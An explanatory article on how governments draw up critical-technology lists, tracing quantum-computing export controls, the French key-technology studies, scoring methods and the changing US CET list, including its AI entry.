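# How critical-technology lists are drawn up and why they lag behind fast-moving fields

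## What a critical-technology list is and what depends on it

A critical-technology list is a document in which a government names the technologies it considers important to its security or its industry. Some lists are a few pages of headings such as "biotechnology" or "directed energy". Others run to hundreds of pages of temperatures, purities and processing speeds. Both kinds go by the same name, but their effects differ greatly. A technology can appear on one list without any legal consequence, while appearing on another makes it an offence to send it abroad without permission.

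The lists are easiest to tell apart by what happens to a company whose product is on one. A priority list names technologies the government wants to lead in or watch. It has no legal effect on the company, though research money may be easier to get. A control list requires the company to get a licence before it exports the product, and often before it shares the related software or technical knowledge. A screening list lets the company go on selling as before, but a foreign investor who wants to buy into it must notify the government or wait for its approval.

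### Quantum computing on three lists

A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical units that obey quantum mechanics, and could solve certain problems much faster than an ordinary computer. One of those problems is breaking some widely used encryption, which explains much of the official interest in the technology. Quantum computing now appears on all three kinds of list, in a different form on each.

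The latest American list of critical and emerging technologies, the CET list, is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). Quantum information is one of its fourteen areas and takes up four lines, which cover computing, sensing, communications, and the components, algorithms and materials behind them. The White House offers these lines as examples, not as a complete description of the area. It tells federal agencies to keep a dedicated research focus on every area, and to favour partnerships with companies while a technology is still young. A quantum start-up could quote the list in a grant application or ignore it. The loose wording does little harm here, and it lets the government name the technology before anyone knows quite what to expect from it. An accompanying table marks several of quantum's security implications as still on the horizon.

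The European Union issued a similar list of ten areas in October 2023. The European Commission's *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023) places quantum among the four areas with the most sensitive and immediate risks. The Commission added that nobody could yet anticipate the results of the risk assessments or any measures that might follow.

A control list needs different language, because an exporter has to be able to tell whether a machine is on it. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on items with both civilian and military uses, added quantum computers to its Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has an export control classification number (ECCN), and the one for quantum computers is 4A906. The entry is based on how many working qubits a machine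 has and how often a standard operation on a pair of qubits goes wrong. It covers a machine with 34 to 99 qubits if the error rate is one in 10,000 or lower, and a machine with 100 to 199 qubits if the rate is one in 1,000 or lower. The maximum error rate keeps rising in steps until 2,000 qubits, at which point the entry covers all machines regardless of error rate.

BIS uses both measurements because either alone would mislead. A small machine with very accurate qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with less accurate qubits, while a large machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them. The entry excludes annealing machines, which work on a different principle and mainly suit optimisation problems. Neighbouring entries cover parts of the supply chain, including purified silicon and refrigerators that can remove at least 600 milliwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above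 absolute zero for more than 48 hours. A sales manager with a data sheet can check all of this in an afternoon, but could not check a product against the four lines in the White House appendix.

The screening list is the newest of the three. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) replaces a 2019 law on foreign investment. According to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026), a law firm's guide, from 17 January 2028 every member state will have to require prior approval for foreign investments in companies active in quantum, semiconductor or AI technologies, among other sectors. All 27 states already screen investments in some form, but the regulation adds a common minimum that they must all screen. The European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) adds that the rules also cover investors based inside the EU whom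 someone outside it ultimately controls. Because screening depends on the company's field of activity, a quantum firm may come under such a law years before it has a machine to ship.

EU governments approve most of the investments they screen. Of those they formally screened in 2024, they cleared 86% without conditions and 9% with conditions, and prohibited 1%, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission released fifth annual report*. For most companies, the burden is therefore delay and legal costs, with a small chance of losing the investor.

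Some of the lists are also linked. Jones Day counts dual-use items among the sectors covered by the new EU law, and the EU's control list describes those items, so a new entry on the control list can also widen investment screening. A priority list has no such automatic effect. Before a heading like "quantum computing" can become a control, someone has to decide which machines are worth controlling and find a measurement that distinguishes them from other machines.

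### The legal terms

A dual-use item is a good, program or body of technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. For example, a printer that builds metal parts for a civil turbine can also build them for a missile. Nearly everything on the Commerce Control List is dual-use, since the United States keeps a separate list for weapons. Dual-use items are awkward to control because governments want the civilian trade, and the civilian and military versions may be the same object.

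An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. For example, an American firm needs one to ship a powerful quantum refrigerator to a laboratory in Shanghai. A licence requirement is not in itself a ban, and some countries are exempt. Zhang (2024) reported in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* that BIS made exceptions for countries that have introduced equivalent controls.

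A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. If an engineer in Chicago explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same office, American law can treat the conversation as an export to China. The rule is based on the idea that people take their knowledge with them when they leave. Because of this rule, an entry on a control list can affect whom a company hires as well as what it sells.

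For quantum technology, that effect was large enough to change the policy. More than half of the degrees in the field at American universities go to temporary residents, and BIS concluded that requiring licences for staff from China, Russia and similar countries would be "devastating" to progress. It let companies keep sharing the technology with such employees if they kept records and reported every year. The permission excludes some people, such as those who work for a company headquartered in one of those countries. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told Zhang that the agency was in effect keeping the status quo while it gathered information, probably so that it could decide later whether to change it. Carl Williams, a quantum consultant, pointed out that even under this lighter arrangement, a small company would have to pay lawyers to learn the reporting rules and then keep up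 with them.

In a foreign investment review, a government examines a foreign buyer's purchase and may block it. From 2028, for example, a fund from outside the EU will need Finland's approval before it can buy a Finnish maker of quantum chips. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, conducts the American reviews. The White House wants to widen the committee's jurisdiction over critical technologies and have it consider whether buyers could get the same technology elsewhere.

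An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on who will use an item, or for what. It can apply to an item that is on no list, which is why people also call it a catch-all. It can also apply to listed items. Since 19 November 2026, for example, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced computing chips to an overseas data centre that rents out significant computing power to Chinese companies. The country where the data centre stands need not matter. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the test is where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, the software with which online shops and social networks choose what to show people, because the agency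 does not see the same threat in them. The same chip in the same building may therefore need a licence or not, depending on who rents it and what they run, which a description of the chip cannot capture. The exporter must find out about its customer's customers, which is much harder than reading a data sheet.

### Where the lists came from

Critical-technology lists grew out of embargo lists. From about 1950 the United States and its allies agreed on goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, through a committee known as CoCom. In 1976 a Pentagon advisory panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, argued that selling a machine mattered less than passing on the knowledge of how to make one, and in 1979 Congress told the Defense Department to identify the knowledge worth guarding. The resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List was supposed to guide export controls, but GAO's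 *Defense Technologies*, an audit for Congress, concluded that it rarely did. After the Cold War, attention moved to industrial competition. The United States published a national list of critical technologies in 1991, and the French industry ministry published a list of a hundred "key technologies" in 1995, both meant to guide research and investment. CoCom had closed by then, and in 1996 a larger group of states began agreeing on common control lists under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus. The current lists date from 2018, when a US law ordered a continuing search for "emerging and foundational" technologies to control. The White House issued its first list of critical and emerging technologies (CET) in 2020, and the EU followed in 2023. These newer lists combine the two older purposes, withholding technology from rivals and getting ahead of them, under the name of economic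 security.

### What it means for a list to lag

Complaints that a list is out of date can refer to four different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A gap in a control list can be an oversight or a decision, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The Commerce Control List had no entry written for quantum computers until September 2024, although quantum information science was already on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies in 2020. Some of that four-year delay may have been worthwhile. An entry needs a measurable boundary, and in 2020 it was far from obvious where to put one. Foreign staff were another concern, because the Bureau of Industry and Security found that a badly designed control could hurt American laboratories more than their rivals.

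An entry may describe the technology wrongly. For years the American list had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits", but developers came to train AI systems largely on graphics processors, general-purpose chips that happened to be good at the arithmetic involved. Anyone who checked only the headings would have thought the list covered this hardware. BIS deleted the entry in 2024 on the ground that a newer one, 3A090, dealt with chips that may be used for machine learning.

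A threshold, the measured value above which an item falls under an entry, may be outdated. The text that BIS reissued in September 2024 still pointed exporters to extra licence requirements for microprocessors that perform five billion calculations a second or more. An ordinary laptop is many times faster than that, so the number no longer separates advanced processors from common ones, though the damage is limited because those requirements concern military users and uses. The threshold in the quantum entry could also become outdated. BIS set its starting point of 34 qubits with a "near-term generation" of machines in mind, and if the technology improves as its makers hope, most machines will eventually exceed a value that only the best exceed now.

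Finally, an item may stay listed after it has become common. Once foreign suppliers sell the same thing freely, a control no longer keeps it from anyone and mostly sends customers to those suppliers. The White House is referring to such controls when it promises to "eliminate or streamline outdated controls". Often the cause is an old threshold, and raising it is enough to release laptops while still controlling supercomputers. Deleting the entry makes sense only if no version of the item is still worth controlling.

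How much this matters depends on the kind of list. If a priority list omits a technology, some research money may go elsewhere for a year or two, but the next edition can add it. On a control list, some errors are harder to reverse than others. A government can lift an outdated control, though companies will have lost some sales, but it cannot recall a design that a company lawfully exported before the technology was listed. This is a reason to list technologies early, but as the quantum case shows, an early control may shut out the people who are building the technology.

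## Choosing which technologies are critical: criteria, panels and scoring

A government that wants a list of critical technologies usually starts with a committee. Officials decide what the list is for and collect candidates, sometimes several hundred. Experts agree on criteria, judge the candidates against them and cut the list to a length that people will read. Someone then writes a description of each remaining technology. Much of the outcome depends on choices about purpose and wording that the committee makes before it compares the technologies.

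France has documented the procedure in unusual detail. Its industry ministry has run a study called *Technologies clés* (key technologies) about every five years since 1995. Each study produces a priority list, which is separate from the list France uses to screen foreign investments. Each edition is named after the year it looks ahead to, so *Technologies clés 2010* (2006), from the Ministère de l'Économie, des Finances et de l'Industrie, describes work the panels did in 2005.

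### What the list is for

Which technologies count as critical depends on the purpose of the list. For the 2010 edition, the ministry counted a technology as key if it could have a structural effect on how competitive and attractive France was as a place to do business. The resulting list included gene therapy and wind turbines with built-in storage, but also piston engines, the treatment of bad smells and, as the last of 83 entries, "technology transfer", which is arguably not a technology. A defence ministry would have made a very different list from the same candidates, and so would the European Commission, which chose its ten areas in 2023 by how transformative a technology is, whether armed forces could use it and whether it could help someone violate human rights.

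How far ahead a list looks matters just as much. The 2010 edition covered technologies that could reach the market between 2010 and 2015. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency who chaired the steering committee, said the list held few breakthrough technologies because the study focused mainly on what would move from the laboratory to the factory within a few years. None of the 83 headings mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. The nearest are the semantic web (a scheme for making web pages readable by machines), data processing, and image analysis for controlling factory processes. The list was a reasonable forecast of what French industry would be selling by 2015, but a reader who used it to find important research would have missed neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, which began to advance rapidly around 2012.

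### From 250 candidates to 83

The 2010 study began in November 2004 and took twelve months. The ministry hired a consortium of five firms, led by the consultancy Erdyn, and they spent the first three months on preparation. They interviewed the ministry's specialists in each industry, reviewed earlier studies and recruited about a hundred experts through letters and the press. The experts came from companies, public research and local development agencies. Anyone could also propose a technology through a website.

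The eight panels met over the next five months. Seven of them each covered a group of economic activities, under headings such as "getting around" and "communicating". The panel on getting around dealt with hotels and travel agencies as well as vehicles. This probably made it harder for scientists to defend the interests of their own discipline, since no panel was devoted to one. The eighth panel, made up of people who worked on regional development, dealt with subjects from all the others.

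Each panel met four times. At the first meeting, the experts discussed the state of their industries. At the second, they drew up a list of candidate technologies by asking which activities mattered most to France and which technologies those activities relied on. At the third, they adjusted the list, worked out the criteria for calling a technology key, and made a first selection. At the fourth, they refined and ranked this selection and noted the obstacles to each technology.

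The third meeting is the weak point because the experts wrote the criteria after seeing the candidate technologies, so anyone with a favourite could have argued for a criterion that suited it. There is no evidence that this happened. Fixing the criteria first would be safer, although experts often find it hard to say what they are looking for until they have examples to argue about.

In the final four months, the consultants reconciled the seven panels' lists, and the ministry's specialists and the steering committee checked the result. Of about 250 candidates, 83 remained. Lebeau called the selection robust, though he did not present it as absolute truth. A second set of panels judging the same candidates could have tested its robustness, but the procedure did not include one.

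Every technology on the list had a description sheet in a common format. Each sheet described the principle behind the technology, the components it depended on and how mature it was. It also covered the technology's markets, its likely effects on jobs, the environment and competitiveness, and the companies and laboratories already working on it in France and abroad. A small firm could look up its market and find the technologies likely to change it. The sheets also showed that eight of the 83 technologies had no link to any of the 66 regional clusters through which France was then supporting innovation.

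Far less information is available about the technologies that the panels rejected. Lebeau regretted that the published report left out what the study had gathered on them. Without the reasons for a rejection, someone judging a list later cannot tell whether the panel overlooked a technology's promise or saw it and had doubts.

### Starting from a need

The previous edition also started from what people need before asking which technology could provide it. *Twelve lessons from 'Key Technologies 2005'* (Durand, 2003) describes how that study identified, selected and characterised 120 technologies (the ministry later gave the number as 119). The study used a set of criteria to choose among the candidates. It described the chosen technologies using a grid, with the functions a market needs on one side and the technical solutions that could fulfil them on the other.

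Food has to stay fresh between farm and shop, to use an example that is not from the study. Refrigerated lorries, airtight packaging filled with nitrogen, and edible coatings all meet this need to some extent. A list of technologies would show them as three unrelated entries, perhaps from three different panels. A grid shows them as rivals, so an official can see that a breakthrough in coatings might make a refrigeration programme less urgent. A grid can also reveal a need that no candidate meets, which a panel that only ranks proposals would never notice.

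Durand drew twelve lessons from the exercise, some about the results and others about how to run a national foresight study, an organised attempt to think about the long-term future of technology. The grid may well be the part of the exercise most worth copying. A government that wants to restrict a technology needs to know about substitutes even more than one that wants to fund it, because a restriction achieves little if buyers can meet the same need another way.

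### Why successive lists look alike

The first French list, in 1995, had 136 technologies, and the third had 83. Lebeau explained that the panels had often preferred to name a whole system rather than the narrower technologies within it, because rich countries now compete more on their command of complex systems than on single components. The study had not fixed in advance how broad an entry should be, so some of the materials technologies on the list accounted for several percentage points of French national income, while other entries were tiny.

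The fourth edition, *Technologies clés 2015*, from the Ministère chargé de l'Industrie, listed 85 technologies and drew on the work of about 250 experts in 2010. Denis Ranque, who chaired its strategic committee, reported that about three quarters of the technologies identified in 2005 were still on the list. He probably meant the 2010 edition, since its panels had met in 2005. A fifth edition, looking towards 2020, followed in 2016.

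Ranque explained that the headings had survived, but the detailed content, the markets and the competitors behind them had changed. Many of the 85 entries were families of technologies, and a broad family name can stay in use after nearly everything in the family has been replaced. The American lists of the 1990s were similarly broad. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and innovation policy, the categories stayed the same from the first assessment in 1991 until 1998: software, microelectronics and telecommunications, advanced manufacturing, materials, and sensors and imaging. Such broad headings keep a list from looking out of date, but they give the reader less information. The "telecommunications" heading stayed the same for those seven years, while the World Wide Web, which it covered, went from an obscure research tool to a mass medium.

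The fourth edition sorted the technologies into two types to make the list more informative. "Diffusing" technologies mostly existed already, and an industry would gain if more of its companies adopted them. "Technologies of the future" were mostly still emerging. The experts classed 23 entries as diffusing and 21 as technologies of the future, and put the other 41 in both groups. The ministry's explanation was that these 41 had many uses but still needed development to reach world level. But with nearly half of the entries in both groups, the distinction is not much help to an official with a limited budget.

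### The American reports and the word "critical"

A 1989 US law required a panel of officials and private-sector members to report every two years on the technologies essential to the country's long-term security or prosperity, and to name no more than 30. An appendix to the third report, the White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995), explains how the government chose the technologies. Officials began with a list of candidates. The relevant federal agencies commented on it, mostly to fill gaps and correct the relative importance given to entries, and a review group of senior officials and presidential advisers approved the result.

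A technology needed to meet only one of the criteria. Some concerned security, such as an essential contribution to future warfighting, and others concerned the economy. One economic criterion was a high rate of discovery, which gave fast-moving fields a way onto the list. Another was whether private companies would invest too little without federal help, for example because no single firm could expect to recover its costs. This criterion is useful because it distinguishes technologies that need government attention from those that are only important, but a technology could fail it and still qualify by meeting another.

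Under another criterion, a technology qualified if it directly and substantially supported a major goal in the research priorities the administration had set out in a May 1994 memorandum. This was close to circular, because the list was supposed to help the government set priorities.

None of this settled what "critical" meant. The White House based the term on the importance of the system that a technology belongs to. On that reading, a turbine blade is critical because a fighter aircraft is, which leaves open what makes the aircraft critical. The year before, Bimber and Popper (1994) had examined the concept and looked for a more meaningful interpretation in *What is a Critical Technology?*, a draft paper for the research organisation RAND.

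Three decades later, NNCTA, a one-year American pilot project on how to assess critical technologies, concluded in *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* that the United States still had no working definition of criticality. Citing Bimber and Popper among others, it argued that earlier lists had often done little more than reflect the interests of the people involved. It also pointed out that the 1989 definition leaves out public health, which the pandemic had shown to be a serious omission. The Takshashila Institution's *A Framework for Identifying Critical Technologies* (2024) found that newer lists from several countries were similarly unclear about what makes a technology critical and what a government should do once it has labelled one critical.

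A vague definition of criticality is useful because it lets agencies with different aims sign the same document. Porter (2010), in *Technology foresight*, judged that the American lists had influenced research spending somewhat, mainly by making people generally aware of certain fields. A list can do that without defining criticality exactly. The vagueness becomes a problem when someone uses the list as a starting point for restrictions, because a technology may have been listed as a good investment rather than because it is dangerous in the wrong hands.

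### What industry said

For the fourth report, the White House asked RAND to find out what industry thought rather than simply update the list. *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998) reports the answers. The researchers held long interviews, mostly on company premises and usually with one senior executive at a time. Managers from 39 firms took part, according to *Critical Technologies* (Popper, 1998), a shorter account of the study. They most often named software, microelectronics and telecommunications, and sensors and imaging, with new materials gaining in importance.

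The interviewers then asked the managers to answer again as technically literate members of the public. The managers now mentioned energy, environmental and biological technologies much more often. They had the same knowledge as before but were answering a different question about what the technology should be critical to. This is probably the clearest evidence that a panel's terms of reference can matter as much as its membership, and it comes from people who had no list to defend. Thirty-nine firms are too few to show what American industry as a whole believed, but the managers' answers shifted whether or not their firms were typical.

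Many of the managers also saw technology as a process involving suppliers, customers and universities as well as inventions, and disliked treating it as a set of separate products. Popper and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the occasional report with a continuing conversation between government, industry and universities. Popper admitted that earlier attempts had failed because such a conversation was hard to keep going in practice, but he hoped that better telecommunications would help.

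### How weights decide the list

The fourth French edition compared the attractiveness of each technology with France's strengths in it. Drolet (2009), in *Analyse de 21 exercices de priorisation menés au Québec, au Canada*, and elsewhere, describes how the Canadian province of Alberta put numbers on much the same comparison when it chose its research priorities in 1995 and 1996. A working group set 18 criteria for a field's attractiveness and nine for the feasibility of research in it, then plotted the fields on these two scales. Sixteen fields looked promising. The group sent questionnaires to 1,200 experts, of whom about 300 replied, and after three rounds it named nine major priorities and seven secondary ones.

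The major priorities scored at least 6.7 for attractiveness and 6.4 for feasibility, while the secondary ones scored at most 6.2 and 5.9. Every major priority therefore beat every secondary one on both scales, so no choice of weights between the two scales could have moved a field from one group to the other. Alberta may really have had such a clear gap between its fields. It is also possible that experts who liked a field gave it high marks for everything, in which case both scales reflected the same general opinion of the field.

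When technologies score well on one criterion and poorly on another, the weights can decide which ones make the list. The following example uses invented scores. Five technologies receive marks out of ten for market value, security importance and domestic strength, and the list has room for three. An industry ministry gives market value 50% of the weight and security 20%, while a defence ministry gives security 50% and market value 20%. Both give domestic strength the remaining 30%.

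| Technology (invented scores) | Market value | Security importance | Domestic strength | Industry ministry's total | Defence ministry's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial software | 9 | 5 | 5 | **7.0** | 5.8 |
| Vaccine production | 6 | 7 | 8 | **6.8** | **7.1** |
| Battery recycling | 8 | 3 | 7 | **6.7** | 5.2 |
| Satellite propulsion | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.4 | **6.6** |
| Quantum sensors | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5.1 | **6.9** |

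For example, the total for industrial software in the industry ministry's column is 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.0. The three technologies that make each list are in bold. Only vaccine production is on both lists, although the two ministries agree on every mark.

With equal weights, vaccine production comes first with 7.0 and industrial software second with 6.3, but the other three technologies tie at 6.0. One extra mark from one persuasive expert would decide which of them takes the last place on the list.

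The result also depends on how the panel combines the marks. Suppose it follows the American approach of 1995 and admits any technology that scores at least eight on any one criterion. All five technologies qualify, so the real selection happens later, when someone cuts the list to three. If the panel instead requires at least five on every criterion, only industrial software and vaccine production qualify, and the most important technology for security is excluded because its market is small.

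How technologies are divided into entries can also change the result. If a panel member splits vaccine production into two methods with the same marks, those methods take two of the three places on either ministry's list. A strict limit on length, such as the American limit of 30, instead encourages panels to merge several technologies under one broad heading. A ranking therefore means little without the marks, the weights and the definitions of the entries. If a panel publishes them, other people can see which of its choices were close.

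### Counting papers and patents

Some researchers would rather rely less on panels. In *Redefining Criticality in a Changing World*, a paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, Kroll and Ferrante (2024) accept that the final choice is political. But they worry that industries can capture a panel for their own ends, and that experts can become so fascinated by a technology that they ignore everything else. The French ministry acknowledged in its 2010 edition that a small panel puts efficiency ahead of diversity of views, and that its conclusions remain those of its members.

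Experts can be wrong about familiar subjects as well. NNCTA notes that solar power was cheaper by 2019 than experts had expected it to be in 2030. It also warns that enthusiasts habitually underestimate how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a product. Panels can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, so no simple correction will fix their errors.

A larger and more varied group is one possible answer. The German research ministry tried this from 2001, partly because it feared that a funding system built around established players would miss new trends. As Drolet recounts, more than 400 people attended the first eight workshops, where they could raise any subject. The process cost two to three million euros a year. It produced 25 themes, from which the minister chose twelve and later five, after online votes and advice from several bodies. Themes such as "life in a networked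 world" might inspire a research programme but would be of little use to an official trying to identify a particular technology.

Another approach is to count publications. The best-known example is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. According to Coughter's summary for SSTI, it covers 64 technologies and uses research papers from 2003 to 2023. For each technology, it identifies which countries and institutions produced the most-cited 10% of papers. The reasoning is that influential research is likely to lead to later patents and breakthroughs.

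Unlike the French panels, the tracker can show who is ahead in each of the 64 fields. Someone had to choose those fields before the counting could start, so a technology left out has no score, however many papers people write about it.

Kroll and Ferrante try to choose critical technologies using patents. They assess whether each technology makes solutions possible in many other fields, how closely it connects with the rest of the country's own technology, and how fast it has grown recently. A technology that does well on all three is an obvious candidate for support. One that is useful in many fields but poorly connected at home is a harder choice, because a government would have to build up the surrounding expertise too. A technology that is well connected but no longer growing deserves temporary help at most. The same technology can therefore be critical in one country and not in another.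 They found that Europe had more technologies that did well on all three criteria, while the United States and China relied on a smaller number of strong drivers, and most of their other technologies were less well connected at home.

Their definition deliberately leaves out dependence on foreign suppliers, which many governments care about. They argue that a government can stop a shipment of metal but can only delay the spread of knowledge, so scarcity should not by itself make a technology critical. This argument is more convincing for ideas than for machines, because a government can block exports of advanced equipment even if everyone has read the relevant patents. The managers in Popper's interviews described American weakness in manufacturing technology as a long-standing problem because it left firms reliant on foreign makers of such equipment.

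Counting papers and patents also introduces a delay, because a paper needs time to attract citations and patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing. A field that grew quickly last year will look small in both sets of data. Much commercial work does not appear at all, and secret work may not either. The White House had this problem in 1995 when it tried to compare American biotechnology with foreign rivals. Much of the foreign research took place inside companies, which had little reason to show competitors their progress. Panels have an advantage here, since an engineer who has worked for a rival or talked to its suppliers may know things that no database contains.

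Porter advises combining methods whose weaknesses offset each other. A panel could start from publication and patent data, so that it has to explain why it left out a fast-growing field, and then add what its members know about unpublished work. Porter also thought that careful foresight has limits in fields that change quickly and unpredictably. He suggested that noticing new developments early may be more useful in those fields than studying the future at length. The French study of 2010 took a year, and the next one began about five years after it, which was probably often enough for a slow-changing technology such as piston engines.

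## Agreeing on one list across a government: the United States and the European Union

Expert panels like the French ones advise a single ministry, which can accept or reject their list. A list for a whole government needs agreement among departments with their own budgets, missions and favoured industries. The United States has issued four editions of such a list since 2020, two of them by formal consensus among 18 departments and offices. In the European Union, the Commission wrote the list itself and postponed the harder negotiation with member states.

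### How eighteen agencies agreed

The first edition of the CET list was an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). Departments and agencies told the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, which technologies were priorities for their own missions. The list named 20 areas in alphabetical order, without describing them. Agricultural technologies presumably came from the Department of Agriculture, and medical and public health technologies from the Department of Health and Human Services.

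Under the strategy, the United States would lead in the highest-priority areas, work as an equal partner with allies in other high-priority areas, and only manage the risks in the rest. But the White House did not assign any of the 20 technologies to a group, so readers could not tell which ones the country meant to lead in.

The second edition took longer to prepare. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, describes the procedure in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022). Its subcommittee for the list brought together experts from 18 departments, agencies and White House offices, including the Departments of Agriculture, Justice and Transportation, NASA and the National Security Agency. Over a year, the experts identified subfields that their organisations thought might be critical to national security,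 and the council issued the result as a consensus. The council involved the same 18 bodies in its *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024).

Almost any research programme that a department already pays for would pass the test of "might be critical". The published procedure also has a step for proposing subfields but none for removing them. An expert who objected to another department's entry would have started an argument with little to gain, since no money depended directly on the list. The council has not published its discussions, so the best evidence of how they went is the resulting text.

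Parts of the text look like a collection of departmental requests. The 2022 area for sensing has 15 subfields, including separate lines for the transport, security, health, energy, building and environmental sectors, and the 2024 list added a line for manufacturing. Yet the council had said it would focus, where possible, on core technologies rather than their applications. The same sensor might work in a hospital and a power station. The simplest explanation is that several departments wanted their own sector listed.

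Other entries are so broad that they seem to exclude almost nothing. The 2022 edition, for example, lists "hardware, firmware, and software" as one subfield of communications. It also names 19 areas in its opening list but gives subfields for only 18. The remaining area, "Networked Sensors and Sensing", has nearly the same name as another and is probably a leftover from an earlier draft that none of the 18 bodies noticed.

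Although the subcommittee worked by consensus, agricultural technologies and medical and public health technologies both lost their headings in 2022, even though the departments responsible had seats on it. The preference for core technologies may have made this easier, because it let the other members refuse a heading without judging anyone's importance. Some of the medical work stayed on the list under biotechnology and pathogen detection.

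The participants probably did not have equal influence either. C4ISRNET's *White House recognizes hypersonics, directed energy as critical technologies* (2022), a report in the defence press, noted that the new edition closely matched a list the Pentagon had adopted a week earlier. It counted five additions: hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), directed energy (weapons such as lasers), nuclear energy, renewable energy and financial technology. Some of these were not entirely new, because the 2020 list already had headings for energy and for distributed ledgers, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. The similarity between the White House and Pentagon lists may mean that a department with a finished text has an advantage in a negotiation, or that the same experts worked on both.

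### Fewer headings, more content

The number of areas has fallen with every edition, but this is a poor guide to how much the list covers.

| Edition | Areas | Subfields | Standard for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | None | Critical, or potentially so, to the national security advantage |
| February 2022 | 19, of which 18 have a description | 103 | Potentially significant to national security |
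| February 2024 | 18 | 122 | Potentially significant to national security |
| August 2026 | 14 | 87 | Critically important to national security, now or in future |

The 2024 list had one fewer area and 19 more subfields than the 2022 list. The subcommittee merged nuclear and renewable energy into one area and moved financial technologies into a new area for data security. Merging areas is easier to agree on than deleting them, because everyone's subject stays on the list.

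The 2026 edition, which came out six months after the council's deadline, is the first to reduce both numbers. It cut sensing from 14 subfields to four and removed all the lines for individual sectors. The White House explained that its standard was narrower and that a technology could be important to national security without qualifying. It has not explained how it compiled the new edition, so it is unclear whether a change in procedure led to the cuts. The same agencies may have met again with stricter instructions, or a few officials may have done most of the cutting.

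Even the 2024 list, the longest of the four editions, omitted post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist attack by quantum computers), which had been a subfield in 2022 and returned in 2026. Two reports on the latest edition, Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* and Mugglehead's *White House cuts data centers, batteries from critical technology list* (2026), presented it as a new addition, an easy mistake if one compares only the last two lists. The gap probably did little harm. Export controls did not depend on the list, since BIS's web page *Emerging Technology Division* dates the agency's control on such encryption methods to May 2019.

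### What changed in the AI entry

AI has been on every edition of the list. The 2024 entry had ten subfields, and the 2026 entry has twelve, some of which come from a formerly separate area for robotics and uncrewed vehicles. The table matches each old subfield with the closest new one.

| 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | Only distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Deep learning | No line |
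| Reinforcement learning | No line |
| Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition and sensor fusion |
| Planning, reasoning and decision-making | The same |
| Foundation models | Foundation models, including language, multimodal and world systems |
| Generative AI, including large language models | Part of the line on foundation models |
| Synthetic data for training and testing | No line |
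| Assurance and assessment | No line |
| Safety, trust, security and responsible use | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security |
| Uncrewed systems and robotics (a separate area) | Robotics; autonomous systems; autonomous command and control |
| No line | Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence |
| No line | Identification and authentication of autonomous agents |
| No line | Techniques for next-generation systems, such as continual learning |

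The loss of the first three lines is a smaller change than it looks. In machine learning, a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning does this with many-layered neural networks, and reinforcement learning does it with rewards for good results. Leading AI systems now typically combine all three, so the terms no longer distinguish parts of the field. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, remain on the list.

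Most of the additions concern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together or compete. Identification and authentication would let a bank's computer, for example, check which agent is requesting a payment and whether it has permission. Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its initial training.

New subfields tend to appear on the list after they have become prominent. In February 2022 the entry had no line for large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. The 2024 edition added them, more than a year after ChatGPT made them famous. The entry gained a line for agents in August 2026, when companies were already using them widely. This delay matters little on a priority list, because the heading "artificial intelligence" already covered these systems. But it does suggest that a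 committee is better at recognizing technologies that are already important than at predicting which ones will become so.

Mugglehead also noted the removal of "responsible use" and of assurance. This is partly a change of vocabulary. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and control means keeping a system within limits even if it behaves in unwanted ways. Many researchers in both fields would describe their work as AI safety, so the new entry arguably covers it more precisely than the old one did. The old entry also covered testing whether a system is accurate, fair or reliable enough to use, and nothing in the new one quite replaces that. Agencies may still fund such testing, since the subfields are only examples.

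In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) pointed out that the US list also omits open-weight AI. Developers of open-weight AI publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the model. A list of technologies can reasonably leave this out, because it is a way of releasing a model, and the same model could be open or closed. The omission is still a limitation, since a government may care more about whether the weights are public than about which technique produced them.

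### Why data centres and batteries left the list

The 2026 edition drops data centres, cloud services and batteries, which were in the 2024 edition, and the White House has not said why. Mugglehead's explanation is based on the strategy's advice that agencies' research funding should complement private investment rather than compete with it. Companies are already spending enormous sums on data centres, so the government may see little need to add its own. A Chinese magazine article, 环球杂志's *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026), similarly interprets the cuts as removing heavily commercialised fields with less bearing on security.

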